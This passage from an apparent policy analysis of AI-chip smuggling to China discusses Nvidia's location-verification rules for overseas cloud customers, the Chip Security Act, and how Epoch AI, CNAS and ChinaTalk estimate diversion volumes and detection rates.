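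The requirement applies to neoclouds, an important group of customers that includes companies like Megaspeed, but not to other foreign buyers, such as resellers or the manufacturers and universities that buy servers for their own use. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or penalize companies that ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could refuse to sell them more chips.

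Nvidia also says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The two measures should work better together, because an inspector could compare the racks in a hall with the list of chips that have reported from it. Nvidia has a conflict of interest, so if BIS relies on this comparison, it should see the raw responses and not just the company's summary.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the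 Commerce Department would study further safeguards.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for more than half a century, and the president has to sign it, so the act is not law as of 5 December.

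The law's effect will depend largely on how the Commerce Department interprets "inventory monitoring". The law will add little to existing paperwork if the department accepts an operator's own list of serial numbers, but a false list will be much harder to maintain if it requires a response signed by the chip. The version of the law that Avellar and Grunewald describe requires techniques that are feasible when it takes effect, so it would allow delay-based verification but not require it.

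An industry group that includes Nvidia argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia has since weakened the feasibility objection by requiring customers to use its own tracking software. The objection about testing is still reasonable, because a working product does not show how often its location estimates are wrong. Congress could address this by requiring a public trial, with chips in known places and independent testers trying to deceive the system, before the government penalises anyone based on a location estimate.

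Compliance costs are a weaker objection, at least for the chipmaker. Even $12.5 million a year is less than the price of 50 of the H100 servers in the Earthmade indictment. Data-centre operators have more reason to worry about privacy. HWSW raises questions about data protection and users' control of their own equipment, and an operator might not want its supplier to know how busy its machines are. Nvidia replies that the program only sends data, that it cannot control or shut down a chip, and that its source code is public. A tool for export control could send less data, because it needs the chip's identity and the timing of its reply but not how hard the chip is working.

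China's government argues that monitoring features could let American agencies collect data, and that Nvidia could hide remote controls deep in its software. XTB's *A New Era for Nvidia's Chips* (2025) describes these claims as unconfirmed. Publishing the source code partly addresses these concerns because experts can see what the program on the customer's server does, but they still can't see what the chip's built-in software does or what Nvidia does with the data it receives. Foreign governments that buy chips legally may share some of China's unease, since the system is meant to let the US government locate the chips. The United States could reassure them by having the system report only which country a chip is in, and by having a company in the buyer's country run the landmark servers under joint audit.

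## Estimates of how many chips are diverted

Exported chips are not all required to respond to location checks, so BIS cannot count the ones that fail to respond. Analysts instead have to estimate diversion from trade statistics, data-centre inventories, sellers' advertisements and known cases. Each method has its own errors, and even the most detailed estimate has an upper limit more than five times its lower one.

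### Two countries' records of the same trade

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Isabel Juniewicz, who made the comparison, considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the server price in the Earthmade indictment, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 chips if each server held eight.

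The comparison is useful because the importer has less need than the exporter to disguise the chips. Selling them is not illegal within China.

Re-exports are the main source of error. A server built in Taiwan might pass through a Malaysian free-trade zone, and China might then record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia leaves it out of its exports. Many such servers could also be ordinary computers that need no licence. Tom's Hardware notes that customs codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these could not explain a sixfold difference.

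Records of individual shipments contain more detail but reveal far less trade. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That is less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named, and expects the true volume to be higher. However, Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* points out that chips can cross borders several times for testing, so a chip named in the records was not necessarily smuggled.

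New York Times reporters looked at prices as well as labels and found that a Malaysian manufacturer had been shipping unlabelled but expensive servers to a Chinese firm that supplies universities and state-owned companies, according to The Indian Express' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*.

### Chips sold and chips installed

Another method compares the number of chips sold to a country with the capacity of its data centres. This can give false results, because sellers may record a sale under the country that receives the invoice. If a head office in Singapore pays for 1,000 servers delivered to Malaysia, those servers will seem to be missing from Singapore.

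Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, notes in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He thinks demand that once went to China moved to these countries. But Chinese companies also rent computing in these countries, and ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI computing. High imports therefore do not show that the chips themselves went on to China.

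The comparison works better for a single company. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 or so could have been in storage. In 2024 a US official visiting one of Megaspeed's data centres found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang to move 240,000 Nvidia*. Epoch AI therefore puts the number that went to China at anywhere from zero to all 50,000.

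Estimating smuggling from the capacity of China's own data centres is harder. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems. Subtracting legal purchases from this known capacity would therefore probably underestimate smuggling.

### Counting what sellers offer

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports a search of three Chinese online marketplaces by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

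Several brokers can advertise the same server, or one that none of them will buy until a customer pays, so counting advertisements can count the same chips more than once. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". A single search also measures stock rather than annual sales, and a dealer who sells out and restocks four times a year handles four times as many chips as that search would show.

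Grunewald and Fist's main estimate instead comes from a simulation based on reported cases. It covers shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and cloud companies that act as fronts for larger orders. The median for 2024 is about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also write that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000. In 2023, their median forecast for 2024 was only 12,500, so it rose about elevenfold as new reports appeared.

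### Where the figure of 660,000 comes from

The widely repeated figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents is Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations. Newer chips count as more than one, so the median corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips.

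The estimate combines two calculations. One multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each handles. The other starts from reported diversions, and a simplified version with midpoints works as follows:

1. The reported cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, or almost 90% between them.
2. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The midpoints are about 106,000 and 55,000. With about 30,000 from the other cases, the total is 191,000.
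3. If 80% of the reporting is accurate, 153,000 remain.
4. If investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the full amount is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 612,000.

The full simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives a median of 530,000 for this calculation. The calculation from sellers gives 700,000. The simplified version shows how much the estimate depends on each assumption.

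| Assumption changed | Result in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 612,000 |
| Only 10% of smuggling detected | 1,530,000 |
| 80% of smuggling detected | 191,000 |
| None of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | 434,000 |
| All of them did | 790,000 |

The detection rate is the assumption that matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based its 25% estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

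Other estimates are broadly similar.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000–440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000–751,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

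The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk built on Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its assumptions about the number and size of sellers largely on theirs. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the size of a typical seller, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

The Information made a larger allegation in November 2026, reporting that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Mint's account of the total includes $4.6 billion of chips imported through Megaspeed and $2 billion through its Malaysian subsidiary. But the $4.6 billion covers all of Megaspeed's known imports, and Nvidia counted well over half of those chips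 at Megaspeed's sites. Unless Nvidia's count was badly wrong, the $7.5 billion includes a lot of hardware that stayed in South-East Asia.

### What share of diversion comes to light?

The main criminal cases with a published value involve $510 million of servers (Super Micro), more than $300 million (Earthmade), $160 million (Operation Gatekeeper) and nearly $40 million (Keelung). The Singapore fraud case adds $390 million, bringing the total to about $1.4 billion. Counting everything Super Micro's customer bought would raise the total to $3.4 billion.

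At about $35,000 each, the price of the H100s in the Earthmade indictment, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be worth $23 billion. Newer chips cost less for the computing they provide. At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, the total is $12 billion. Prosecutors have therefore brought cases over somewhere between 6% and 29% of the estimated value. Across Epoch AI's full range, the share could be anywhere from under 3% to about two-thirds.

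This ratio cannot confirm that a quarter of smuggling is detected, because Epoch AI assumed that rate when it calculated the total. The calculation from sellers is a better check because it does not depend on that assumption. Its median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the 153,000 left after the discounts above are 22% of that. But its 90% range runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million, which would put the detection rate anywhere between 7% and 67%.

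Detection also does not always lead to prosecution. US agencies began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but no charges against the company have become public. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* carries a Bloomberg report that BIS paused its work on the case in late 2025 at the Justice Department's request, although it had enough evidence to proceed. Cases that are prosecuted reach court late. The Earthmade charges, for example, came only after Epoch AI had published its estimate. The $1.4 billion also includes unproven allegations and some chips that agents seized before export.

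When investigators catch someone who has been smuggling for two years, they can also trace the earlier sales, so they may eventually find a quarter of the chips while stopping very few in transit. Even a reliable detection rate would therefore not measure a smuggler's chance of losing the next shipment.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia used to say that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. In 2025 the Financial Times estimated that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in about three months. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that AI servers were too heavy to smuggle in large numbers, and told reporters in Taipei that a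 Blackwell system "is nearly two tons". This argument was weak because freight companies deliver such systems to lawful buyers every day.

The later American and Taiwanese indictments describe this kind of bulk freight. On 3 December 2026 Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He blamed companies several sales removed from Nvidia and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

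Nvidia's failure to find proof is not strong evidence that Megaspeed diverted no chips. Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but according to shipping records, more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*, which relays The New York Times' findings, also reports that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance.

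### Does smuggling defeat the controls?

Grunewald and Fist believe that smuggling significantly undermines the controls, but they want the United States to enforce them better rather than abandon them. Judging by their own figures, the controls still seem to have an effect. In their median case, smuggled chips made up 10% of the AI training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. The rest came from Huawei and from the weaker H20 chips that Nvidia could then legally sell to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is much higher, at about a third of China's total AI computing power, but that is only 3% of the world's.

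The evidence on prices is less favourable to the controls. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice what the manufacturer charges, a significant markup but one that a well-funded company can pay.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations, thinks the controls are failing for a different reason. He argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that they have pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips and software, which may create a stronger competitor. Huang, who has a commercial interest, said in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying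 AI Race*, The Japan News, 2025).

Chinese production is still far behind, though Castro may prove right in the long run. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Better estimates of smuggling would not settle this disagreement, because stopping all smuggling would give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei.
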